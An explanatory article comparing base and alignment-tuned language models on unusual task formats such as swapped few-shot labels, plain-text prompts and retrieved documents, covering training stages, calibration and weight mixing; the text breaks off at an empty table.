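# Does alignment tuning make language models less reliable on unusual task formats than their base versions?

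## What are base and tuned models, and what makes a task format unusual?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers usually build one in two steps. They first train the network to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer requests as a helpful assistant would. This second step, called alignment tuning or post-training, produces a tuned model, which companies release under labels such as "instruct" or "chat". Almost all public chatbots are tuned models.

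Tuning makes a model far easier to use, but its effect on performance is less clear for tasks that assistants rarely get, such as an odd pattern shown only through examples, or half a document with no request attached. A tuned model might handle these less reliably than its base model, depending partly on the data and rewards used in each stage of training.

### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion tokens of selected "midtraining" data followed, and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can take in. At every position the input is the text so far and the target is the token that actually came next. The model gives a text of *n* tokens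 the probability

$$p_\theta(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, and training adjusts θ to make the real documents more probable.

This objective does not favour right answers over wrong ones. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then explains the mistake. A base model that continues a question with "C", followed by an explanation of why C is incorrect, has predicted that kind of textbook well. When a base model is given only a request, its continuation is often not a reply. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, list the typical outcomes: the model repeats the question, adds further questions, gives background, or answers incoherently or unhelpfully.

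Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but each training example is now a request paired with a good response, with markers separating the two. As Chan and colleagues explain, only the response tokens count towards the loss, the error that training reduces, so the model learns to produce responses but doesn't practise producing requests. To train InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, and used roughly 13,000 prompts in the SFT stage (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

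In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank the model's responses to a prompt instead of writing an ideal one. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give higher scores to responses people prefer. The language model then responds to more prompts, the reward model scores each whole response, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model. The only feedback on each response is a single number, which reflects tone, length, layout and correctness to whatever extent the labellers cared about each.

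*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Given a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

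Reasoning training, the latest addition, is either SFT on long worked solutions or reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, with no SFT. The plain-text prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant and asked for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and correct use of the tags, weighted equally. The main model, R1, went through SFT on a few thousand conversational examples, reinforcement learning, more SFT on mixed material, and a final round of reinforcement learning. That round used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps.

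Developers combine these stages in different ways, and you can't always tell from a model's label which ones it went through. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built an "Instruct" and a "Think" variant from one base, applying SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to build Olmo 3, reports that the Instruct variant also went through the SFT stage on reasoning traces, because that stage made it better at mathematics and code.

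### The chat template, and one task written three ways

A tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. A chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into such a sequence. It typically marks each message as coming from the user, the assistant or the "system" (standing instructions on how the model should act), and many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message.

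Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face shows two models that use different markers despite sharing a Mistral-7B base, and warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the templates of five popular tuned models. One of them, DeepSeek-7B-Chat, uses just the plain words "User" and "Assistant".

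Suppose the task is to give the French word for cheese. As a document to continue, it could be a line from a travel guide:

> At the market in Lyon you will want bread (pain), milk (lait) and cheese (

As a few-shot prompt, which shows the task through several solved examples, it could be a list:

> bread → pain
>
> milk → lait
>
> cheese →

In a chat request, the input consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the sentence "What is the French word for cheese?", a marker that ends that turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

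The correct word is *fromage* in every case. The travel guide contains no explicit task, and the list shows the task only through a pattern. That pattern also sets the form of the answer, which is one lower-case word followed by a new line. The chat request includes an explicit task but leaves the form open, so a single word and a friendly full sentence are both good replies.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used the term "in-context learning" for picking up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the model's weights. They called a prompt with an instruction but no examples "zero-shot", and their "few-shot" prompts typically held 10 to 100 examples. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The difference matters most when the pattern in the prompt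 never appeared in training.

### Five things "unusual" can mean

A task format is unusual here if it differs greatly from the prompts used in tuning. Those prompts are usually requests of moderate length, written in ordinary words inside the chat template. But tuning data vary, so a format may be unusual for one tuned model and not for another. Most of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used stated the task as an instruction, but some gave two stories about a frog and left the model to write another, and some supplied only the beginning of a story.

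At least five different departures go by the name of "unusual format":

- Examples that contradict the model's expectations. A few-shot prompt might label every glowing film review "negative" and every hostile one "positive", so that the correct next label is the one that looks wrong. In-context steerability is the ability to let information in the prompt override what the model would otherwise expect.
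- Plain text or documents with no conversation in them, such as half a news report, a server log or a column of survey answers. There is no request, and often no chat template either.
- Odd output rules stated in words. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, told models to extract an answer from the documents in the prompt, and to respond with the string "NO-RES" if none of the documents contained it.
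- Unfamiliar wording or punctuation of an ordinary request. The user writes in capitals throughout, say, or puts a semicolon where most people would put a colon.
- Great length. Olmo 3 can take in about 65,000 tokens, and its developers trained it on long documents for this purpose before tuning began. Tuning material can be much shorter: DeepSeek-AI capped sequences at 8,192 tokens when it trained its reward model for helpfulness.

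The answer need not be the same for all five. Tuning trains models to do something close to following an output rule stated in words. Labellers for InstructGPT recorded whether each response kept to constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, and Ettinger and colleagues treat precise instruction following as a separate domain for reinforcement learning. Continuing a half-finished document, by contrast, is what models do throughout pretraining but rarely in tuning. Tuning could plausibly make the same model better at following the rule and worse at continuing the document.

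### Three measures of reliability

"Reliable" also covers two things, correct content and the requested form. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia as a single uppercase word. A model could answer "The capital is Canberra.", which is correct but in the wrong form, or "SYDNEY", which has the right form but is false. Format compliance is the share of responses that have the form the prompt asked for, whether or not the content is right, and it should be scored separately from correct content. Ouyang and colleagues already made this kind of separation by having labellers rate overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer separate yes-or-no questions about constraints and about made-up facts.

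Reliability also depends on how much a model's score varies across equivalent prompts, which an average doesn't show. A model that scores 80 per cent on each of ten phrasings of a task is more reliable than one whose scores range from 60 to 100, even if both average 80. None of the training signals described above directly compares a model's answers to two phrasings of the same request.

Scoring tends to mix content with format. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* that classification and extraction tasks need short, exact answers, and that chatty responses are hard for a program to parse. Cuconasu and colleagues counted a response as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so a polite preamble alone didn't make it wrong. On one dataset, however, they also cut responses off after 15 tokens. A preamble can use up most of that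 limit, so a tuned model can lose points without having lost any knowledge.

A base model may write "C" and then go on to call C a mistake, and a scoring program that reads only the letter will miss this. For this reason, Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's errors are little evidence about its reasoning unless the researcher has made sure that the output is an attempt at the answer. They doubt that few-shot examples, the obvious way to ensure this, work well in practice, since the model may only be copying surface features of the examples, such as their layout or the mix of labels.

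### What released pairs can and cannot show

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish both a base and a tuned version, as with Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. The two versions share the same architecture and pretraining, so any difference in their results on the same task must come from the tuning or from how the researcher prompted each one.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), a study of how models describe themselves, separates these two causes. It runs the base model on plain text, the tuned model on the same text, and the tuned model with its chat template. Comparing the first two runs isolates the effect of the weights, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the template.

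Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows only the total effect of tuning. To separate the effects of each stage, a researcher needs to know what the stages were and what data they used. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an open tuning recipe, notes that advances in post-training often come without open resources or recipes. İrsoy and colleagues note that checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from partway through tuning are also rarely available. Olmo 3 is an exception, with data and checkpoints published for every stage. For some tuned models, such as Qwen 3 32B, even the base model has not been released.

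The base model is also a less pure baseline than its name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, before any tuning. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively clean. If a base model has already learned some assistant-like behavior, comparing it with its tuned version will understate the effect of assistant-style training.

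### The alignment tax

People have worried about an alignment tax, meaning ability lost as a side effect of making a model helpful and harmless, for about as long as tuned assistants have existed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) looked for such a tax at Anthropic before applying any RLHF. They gave models a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations to make them behave as assistants, and checked whether their other abilities suffered. Small models typically got worse at tasks such as coding, while large ones did about as well as without the prompt.

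Ouyang and colleagues then found a tax from RLHF itself. Their model fell behind GPT-3 on several public datasets, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and a French-to-English translation dataset. Mixing some pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced these losses, and labellers liked the responses just as much. All four datasets are standard tests, so the result doesn't show whether the tax is higher on unusual formats.

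## Can tuned models follow examples that contradict their expectations?

Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax on datasets that use words in their ordinary senses. When the labels in a few-shot prompt are swapped, a model can follow the prompt only by relying on the examples rather than on the meanings it has learned for those words.

### Swapped labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, turned this idea into a test. They took six datasets with two labels each, on matters such as film sentiment, hate speech and duplicate questions, and swapped the labels in the examples. Each prompt held 16 examples per label. A much shorter one might read:

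> Input: A warm and very funny film. Output: negative
>
> Input: Two hours I will never get back. Output: positive
>
> Input: The cast is superb throughout. Output: negative
>
> Input: I left before the end. Output:

A model that follows the meaning of the words will answer "negative", while one that follows the pattern in the examples will answer "positive". The researchers left the answer key unswapped, so "positive" counts as a mistake and a low score means the model followed the examples. Suppose a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly with ordinary labels. It will still score 80% if it ignores the swap, but 20% if it adopts the swap completely. Guessing gives 50%, so only a score below 50% shows that the examples overrode the model's expectation.

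With every label swapped, Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version, never scored below chance at any of its three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters). The two models share their pretraining, so the tuning must have caused the difference. That tuning was SFT on a collection of standard language tasks phrased as instructions, with ordinary words as labels. All of that data trained the model to take "positive" to mean positive. Flan-PaLM had no RLHF, so the result may not carry over to assistants trained on human preferences.

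At least one tuned model followed examples whose labels had been swapped. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, from the InstructGPT family, scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with all of them swapped. The GPT-3 base models, including the largest, fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues declined to compare the two families because they couldn't tell whether the tuned models came from the same base, so the difference may not be due to tuning. Still, text-davinci-002 shows that tuning doesn't always cause the failure seen in Flan-PaLM.

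### Labels with no meaning

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with arbitrary words, so that "negative" became "foo" and "positive" became "bar". The model has no expectation about which word describes a good film, so it has none to override or rely on, and must work out the mapping from the examples.

Here the tuned model, Flan-PaLM, did better than its base model, PaLM, most clearly at the smallest size, where it scored 9.6% higher and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Flan-PaLM's training included few-shot prompts, so it had practice inferring a task from examples, though never with labels like these.

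Tuning improved Flan-PaLM's performance on prompts that used "foo" and "bar" as labels but worsened it on prompts that swapped "positive" and "negative", even though the first kind is at least as strange. The worse performance came from the conflict with the labels' usual meanings rather than from strangeness alone. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning strengthens both the ability to learn a new mapping and the reliance on word meaning, but strengthens the reliance on word meaning more.

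### The Spectrum Suite measurement

Swapping labels is only one way to contradict an expectation, and a rather artificial one. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectrum Suite, a much wider collection of over 90 tasks from more than 40 data sources. Each task has a short description and a series of examples, and the model must predict the next output. Many tasks are about one person. For example, the model might have to predict a respondent's next answer to the World Values Survey from their earlier ones. Other tasks involve predicting draws from a random process, such as flips of a biased coin, or adding to a collection of similar texts, such as haiku.

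The researchers compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The base models received plain text with the headings "Description:", "Input:" and "Output:". The researchers tried that prompt and two chat-style ones on the tuned models, and kept whichever gave the best result. This favours the tuned models, so a badly chosen template is unlikely to explain their losses.

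Each comparison in the table below covers one task and one model family. "Loss" measures how little probability a model gave to the right answer, so higher is worse.

| Measure | Comparisons | Tuned worse | No significant difference | Tuned better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Accuracy, general ability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| Loss on fixed-choice tasks, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
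| Loss on fixed-choice tasks, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss on free-text tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |

(The published counts for accuracy add up to 75 and 23, one short of the stated totals in each case.)

On Spectrum Suite, tuning lowered accuracy five times as often as it raised it. Two of the seven improvements came from predicting which chatbot response a particular person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning trains a model to do. The same procedure gave nearly the opposite result on the eight general ability tasks, which include science questions, reading comprehension and sorting film reviews with ordinary labels.

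These counts don't show how large the changes were. On the five fixed-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues held back to test their own training method, the change in accuracy from base to tuned models ranged from −5.7 to +6.6 percentage points. The 15 changes average almost exactly zero. Someone who wants a single best guess from the model would hardly notice the difference on those tasks.

### Why loss looks so much worse than accuracy

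Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first. Loss equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Suppose people like the respondent choose a survey question's three options 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A base model assigns exactly those probabilities, while a tuned model gives 98% to the most popular option and 1% to each of the others. Both models rank the same option first, so their top choices are right half the time. But the base model's average loss is about 1.0 and the tuned model's is about 2.3, because the tuned model's loss is 4.6 whenever somebody picks a less popular option.

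Something similar happened with real models. On the World Values Survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% for the base version to 40.4% for the tuned one, while its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Loss can also rise when a model spreads its probability over several wordings of the same answer, because only one wording is counted as correct. This matters most for free text, where there are many ways to write nearly the same thing.

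Calibration is a more direct check on overconfidence. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For Gemma on the World Values Survey task, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points in the base version and 22.3 in the tuned one. Tuned Gemma and tuned Qwen were worse calibrated than their base versions on all five held-back tasks. But tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five, so overconfidence of this kind depends on the tuning recipe.

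How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A researcher simulating a thousand survey respondents needs the probabilities to be right. If a tuned model gives 98% probability to one answer, nearly all the simulated respondents will choose it. For a program that uses only a single label, the accuracy figures matter instead.

### Calling up a skill or overriding an expectation

Sorensen and colleagues explain the contrast between the two sets of tasks by the different purposes the examples serve. In a general ability task, the examples elicit something the model can already do. A few solved science questions show the model that it should answer science questions, and in what form, but they don't contain the answer to the next one. In the survey task, the respondent's earlier answers are the main evidence about what this person thinks, and the model has to use them to override its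 guess about people in general. This second ability is in-context steerability. On this account, tuning preserves or improves the first use of examples and damages the second.

Alternatively, tuned models may do well on the general ability tasks because the tasks are familiar, whatever purpose the examples serve. These tasks are well-known benchmarks, and developers tune models with such tests in mind. Sorensen and colleagues themselves list overfitting to particular benchmarks among the possible causes, along with strong expectations left by tuning and too much training on tasks with one right answer.

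The experiments of Wei and colleagues help separate these explanations. Film reviews with ordinary labels are a familiar test. Swapping the labels changes only whether the examples agree with the model's expectation, and that is enough to reveal the weakness in Flan-PaLM. The foo/bar result also fits, since tuning helped with those prompts, which are unfamiliar but contradict nothing. Two quite different experiments therefore support the distinction, though the cleaner one used a model with an old and unusual kind of tuning.

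Spectrum Suite also has limits as a test of unusual formats. The tests used at most 1,024 tokens of context, which left room for 21 examples in the survey task but only two or three in some others. A tuned model that needs more examples to adjust its predictions would look unsteerable under this limit, even if it matched its base version after a hundred. All three model pairs had between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Many of the tasks also require the model to predict human opinions and tastes in an ordinary multiple-choice form, and a model that is bad at guessing what one person thinks about religion can still be able to copy an odd layout.

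### Training a model toward one side

Released pairs of base and tuned models show only the total effect of tuning, so Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran the training themselves in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Each question was about an everyday decision and had two answers that expressed different values, such as putting personal goals or the group's goals first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side, and tested the models during training on questions they had not been trained on.

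For each test question, the researchers described one of the two values and told the model to answer according to it, even if that contradicted its usual recommendation. They repeated this with the other value and counted the model as steerable on that question only if it complied both times. All the models were highly steerable at the start, but as training went on they increasingly gave the trained answer regardless of the instruction. This happened with SFT on all three models, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama-3.1. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model worsened this loss of steerability.

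The models had largely stopped recognising which answer went with which value, and only a small share of the failures were outright refusals to follow the instruction. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the Llama models just to match answers to values, steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained preference. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the matching questions and the steering instructions, but it was quick enough to suggest that the ability was still partly there.

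This experiment steered the model with a written instruction, not swapped examples, and its training was deliberately one-sided, which commercial tuning usually isn't. GPT-4.1 mini had already been commercially tuned before the experiment and could still argue either side, so general tuning had evidently not removed its ability to take a stated point of view. But repeatedly rewarding one answer to a question can make the opposite answer hard to get, even by asking for it. Flan-PaLM's training on ordinary labels may have had a similar effect.

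### Small open models and the "zero" override rate

Wei and colleagues found that small base models mostly ignored swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of the kind people run on their own machines, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that they cannot follow swapped labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task.

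That figure is zero by definition. The override rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped label:

$$P\big[f(x)=y^*(x)\ \text{and}\ f(x)=\phi(y^*(x))\big],$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, *y*\* is the true label and φ is the swap. Since the swap always changes the label, no answer can match both. A model that followed the swapped examples perfectly would also get a rate of zero.

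The ordinary accuracy scores in the same paper are more useful, because they include the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results on the five tasks with two labels, after eight examples, in per cent:

| Task | Base, ordinary labels | Tuned, ordinary labels | Base, swapped labels | Tuned, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9 | 92.5 | 37.4 | 47.4 |
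| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2 | 93.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 71.1 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 71.6 |

Lower scores with swapped labels again mean that the model followed the examples more. The base version followed them more on four of the five tasks, and on both sets of film reviews it scored clearly below 50%. So an 8-billion-parameter model can at least partly follow swapped labels, and tuning made it follow them less. The exception, paraphrases, is weak evidence the other way, because the tuned model also did worse on that task with ordinary labels. On hate speech, the base model scored only 40.5% with no examples, so a score below 50% on that task doesn't by itself prove that it followed the swapped labels.

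Two features of the test probably kept all the models from following the swapped labels more closely. First, eight examples is few. Wei and colleagues had used 32, and scores in this test were still dropping fast, with the base model on SST-2 going from 66.4% with four swapped examples to 37.4% with eight. Second, the prompt opened with a normal instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, which the swapped examples contradicted. Tuned models are trained to follow instructions, so part of the gap may come from the weight they give the instruction rather than an inability to learn from the examples. Krishna Kumar left out responses that matched no label, so chatty or malformed answers don't explain the gap.

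Other work also suggests that some models can follow examples that contradict their expectations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, a 2025 comparison of model architectures, found that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters picked up swapped labels on tasks about understanding a given text, and that three of these models improved more as the number of examples grew. By contrast, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "Yes" and "No" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and found that putting examples in the prompt worked badly while fine-tuning worked much better. A small model's ability to follow a swap seems to vary a good deal with the task.

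### Newer tests, with and without tuning

Following the labels in a prompt can make a model less accurate. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small base models eight examples all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models got at most 12% of such items right, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples used both labels equally. When the labels were assorted nonsense words such as "vex" and "orb", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The models treated the labels in the prompt as the only permitted answers.

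Tuned models made the same mistake when Liu prompted them with plain text. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding the chat template cut the gap between one-label and balanced prompts to 18 percentage points, though the template's effect varied between model families. The weights are the same with and without the template, so how strongly a tuned model follows its examples depends partly on whether the prompt looks like a conversation. In this test, the model less influenced by its examples is more reliable. That resistance helps a user who has mislabelled some examples by accident, but not one who has swapped the labels on purpose.

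In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) ran the closest recent repeat of the original experiment. They gave models twelve examples of a sorting task, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food, once with ordinary labels and once with the two labels swapped. They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the label the examples called for divided by the probability of the other label. A margin of 0 means the two labels were equally probable, and a margin of 1 means the label the examples called for was about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

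In the Qwen3 base models, the margin with swapped labels rose from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to +1.05 at 8 billion. This matches the trend with size that Wei and colleagues reported, but in a single modern family of models far smaller than PaLM.

To see what tuning changed, Gao and Gao split the margin into two parts, the effect of the examples and the effect of word meaning. The two favor the same answer when the labels are ordinary and opposite answers when the labels are swapped, so half the sum of the two margins gives the effect of the examples, and half the difference gives the effect of word meaning. In Qwen3-4B, tuning raised the effect of the examples from 2.87 to 7.30 and the effect of word meaning from 2.52 to 6.75. Gao and Gao had predicted that tuning would strengthen only the effect of meaning, but it multiplied both by roughly two and a half, and the ratio of meaning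 to examples rose only from 0.88 to 0.92.

With swapped labels, the model still favored the examples by a narrow average margin, 0.35 before tuning and 0.55 after. Qwen3-4B shows no sign of the one-sided shift toward word meaning that Wei and colleagues saw in Flan-PaLM, although this is one model pair and four simple sorting tasks. Tuning instead made the margins larger. If every margin grows by the same factor, the model makes the same choices with much more confidence, so its accuracy doesn't change but its wrong answers add far more to the loss. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger Qwen3 14B on the World Values Survey task, where tuning changed accuracy by half a percentage point and raised the loss from 1.74 to 4.35.

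## Do base models do better when the task is set by examples or documents?

Swapped labels show what happens when examples contradict what a model has learned, but most few-shot prompts contain a few ordinary questions with ordinary answers, followed by one more question for the model to answer. These prompts, and prompts that give reference documents followed by a question, are unusual for a tuned model only because they aren't formatted as a conversation. If tuning made models worse in general at picking up tasks from plain text, base models should do better on these prompts too.

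Several studies report that base models do better than tuned models when the task is set by examples or documents, some by wide margins. But where the margins are widest, much of the difference comes from how the researchers prompted the models, sampled their responses and graded them. In the broadest comparison, base and tuned models did about equally well on average.

### Eighteen pairs on plain few-shot prompts

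İrsoy and colleagues compared 18 pairs of open-weight models on 21 standard language tasks, from trivia and reading comprehension to picking out names in financial text. Every prompt was plain text. A trivia prompt, for instance, had a question, the word "Answer:" and the answer, then a new question followed by "Answer:". Twelve of the tasks came with one solved example, and none had more than 20.

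On eight multiple-choice tasks, the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability instead of having it write an answer, so a chatty style couldn't lower its score. Eleven other tasks required a written answer, which the researchers usually scored by its word overlap with the reference answer, and extra words lower that score. The remaining two tasks used both methods. When the researchers had tried several prompts or scoring methods on one dataset, they kept the best result.

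The base model had the higher average in nine of the 18 pairs, and the tuned model in the other nine. Overall, the base models led by only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. Base models scored higher in both sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, in the first version of Mistral 7B, and in two OLMo models. Tuned models scored higher in all five pairs from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3, in a later version of Mistral 7B, and in Mistral Nemo, Gemma 2 and the larger OLMo 2. Within the Llama and Mistral 7B families, the base model scored higher only in the older releases.

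İrsoy and colleagues also wanted to know what happens between the two endpoints, so they made intermediate models by mixing the weights of each pair:

$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}).$$

λ ranges from 0, which gives the base model, to 1, which gives the tuned model. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.80 in the tuned one, setting λ to 2/8 makes it 0.50. The same rule applies to every weight and requires no training. The researchers tried nine values of λ, in steps of one eighth.

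To measure what a mixture loses as an assistant, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses to open-ended requests with those of a GPT-4 model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, with a correction for length. These are the results for the largest Llama models:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Win rate compared with tuned model, in points |
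|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

Tuning lowered Llama 2 70B's score by 3.9 points and Llama 3 70B's by 1.9, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's by 0.8 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 1.0. The best mixture also moved steadily towards the tuned model. Some of the change comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. Tuning lowered Llama 2 70B's MMLU score from 69.2 to 63.6 but raised Llama 3.1 70B's from 78.8 to 82.7. MMLU is one of the most widely reported tests, so developers have a strong reason to improve their scores on it, and a gain there may not carry over to other few-shot tasks.

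The best λ was below 1 in all 18 pairs, but chance alone would produce this result in about 16 of them if λ made no difference, because only one of the nine settings is λ = 1. The size of the gains is better evidence that λ matters. In 15 pairs, the best mixture beat both the base and the tuned model by more than half a point, and the largest gain was 2.5 points, for Llama 3 8B. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose λ on the same tasks they used to report the score.

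A partly tuned model did best in 17 of the 18 pairs, and the base model did best only in Mixtral 8x22B. This suggests that some of what tuning teaches is useful on few-shot prompts, but that full tuning goes too far. The best amount of tuning also depends on the task. For Llama 3.1 70B, full tuning was best on MMLU, while λ = 1/8 was best on trivia questions.

The mixture with the best few-shot score had a lower win rate than the tuned model in every pair where the researchers measured it. But in large models, a milder mixture could avoid most of this loss. At λ = 5/8, Llama 2 70B's win rate stayed within 1% of the tuned model's, and its few-shot score improved by 5.9% to about 64.5, nearly the base model's score.

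### Answering from retrieved documents

Many assistants answer questions with the help of a search program, which finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues reported that, in this setup, base models beat tuned ones by 20% on average. They tested four pairs of base and tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon), all compressed to 4 bits per weight. The questions came from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets, and each prompt included one to ten short Wikipedia passages.

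The 20% is a relative lead, and it varied widely. With both versions reading plain text, the base model's lead ranged from −8% for Mistral on Natural Questions to +186% for Llama 3 on TriviaQA. The Llama 3 lead was so large because the tuned version, without its chat template, wrote random text when the prompt held fewer than four passages. On TriviaQA it scored 4.1% with one passage and 58.6% with ten, while the base model scored 44.6% and 65.1%. On Natural Questions with ten passages, the two versions were less than half a point apart. The tuned model could read the passages well enough, but it often failed to treat a short plain-text prompt as a task, which makes it less reliable for someone who needs a model to work without a template.

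Adding the chat template didn't reliably help. On Natural Questions with one passage, the Llama 2 base model scored 23.88%. Llama 2 Chat, the tuned version, scored 16.06% on the same plain text and 3.36% with its template. About 8 points of the total gap came from the weights and about 13 from the template. Cuconasu and colleagues found that the templated models didn't follow the instruction to answer briefly. The prompt layout probably encouraged this. The plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:" and the model continues from there, but the template puts "Answer:" inside the user's turn, so the model starts a new reply. One reply opened with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which uses more than half of the 15 tokens allowed on this dataset.

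The token limit doesn't explain the whole gap. On TriviaQA, which allowed 50 tokens, Llama 2 Chat with its template scored 23.35% with one passage, against 55.85% for the base model. In the reply just quoted, the model went on to name the wrong actor as the Penguin in the *Batman* television series, although the first passage in the prompt gave the right one.

The scoring also rewarded models for ignoring the instructions. The prompt instructed them to respond "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, but only responses containing the reference answer counted as correct. With one TriviaQA passage, the answer was present for just 39.15% of questions, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly could score no higher than that. The Llama 2 base model scored 55.85%, so for at least one question in six it gave the correct answer when it should have responded "NO-RES". It scored almost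 the same, 55.57%, in a separate test with no passages, so it was probably answering largely from memory.

Llama 2 Chat, reading plain text, gave the required "NO-RES" in 30.23% of the cases that called for it when there was one passage. That is poor, but the base model seldom gave it at all. Cuconasu and colleagues then removed the rule from the prompt. They also tried a different prompt that kept the rule but asked for a "proof", meaning a supporting quotation from the passages. This prompt included a solved example and allowed 200 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama 2 pair under each prompt, in per cent, averaged over the different numbers of passages:

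| Prompt | Dataset | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
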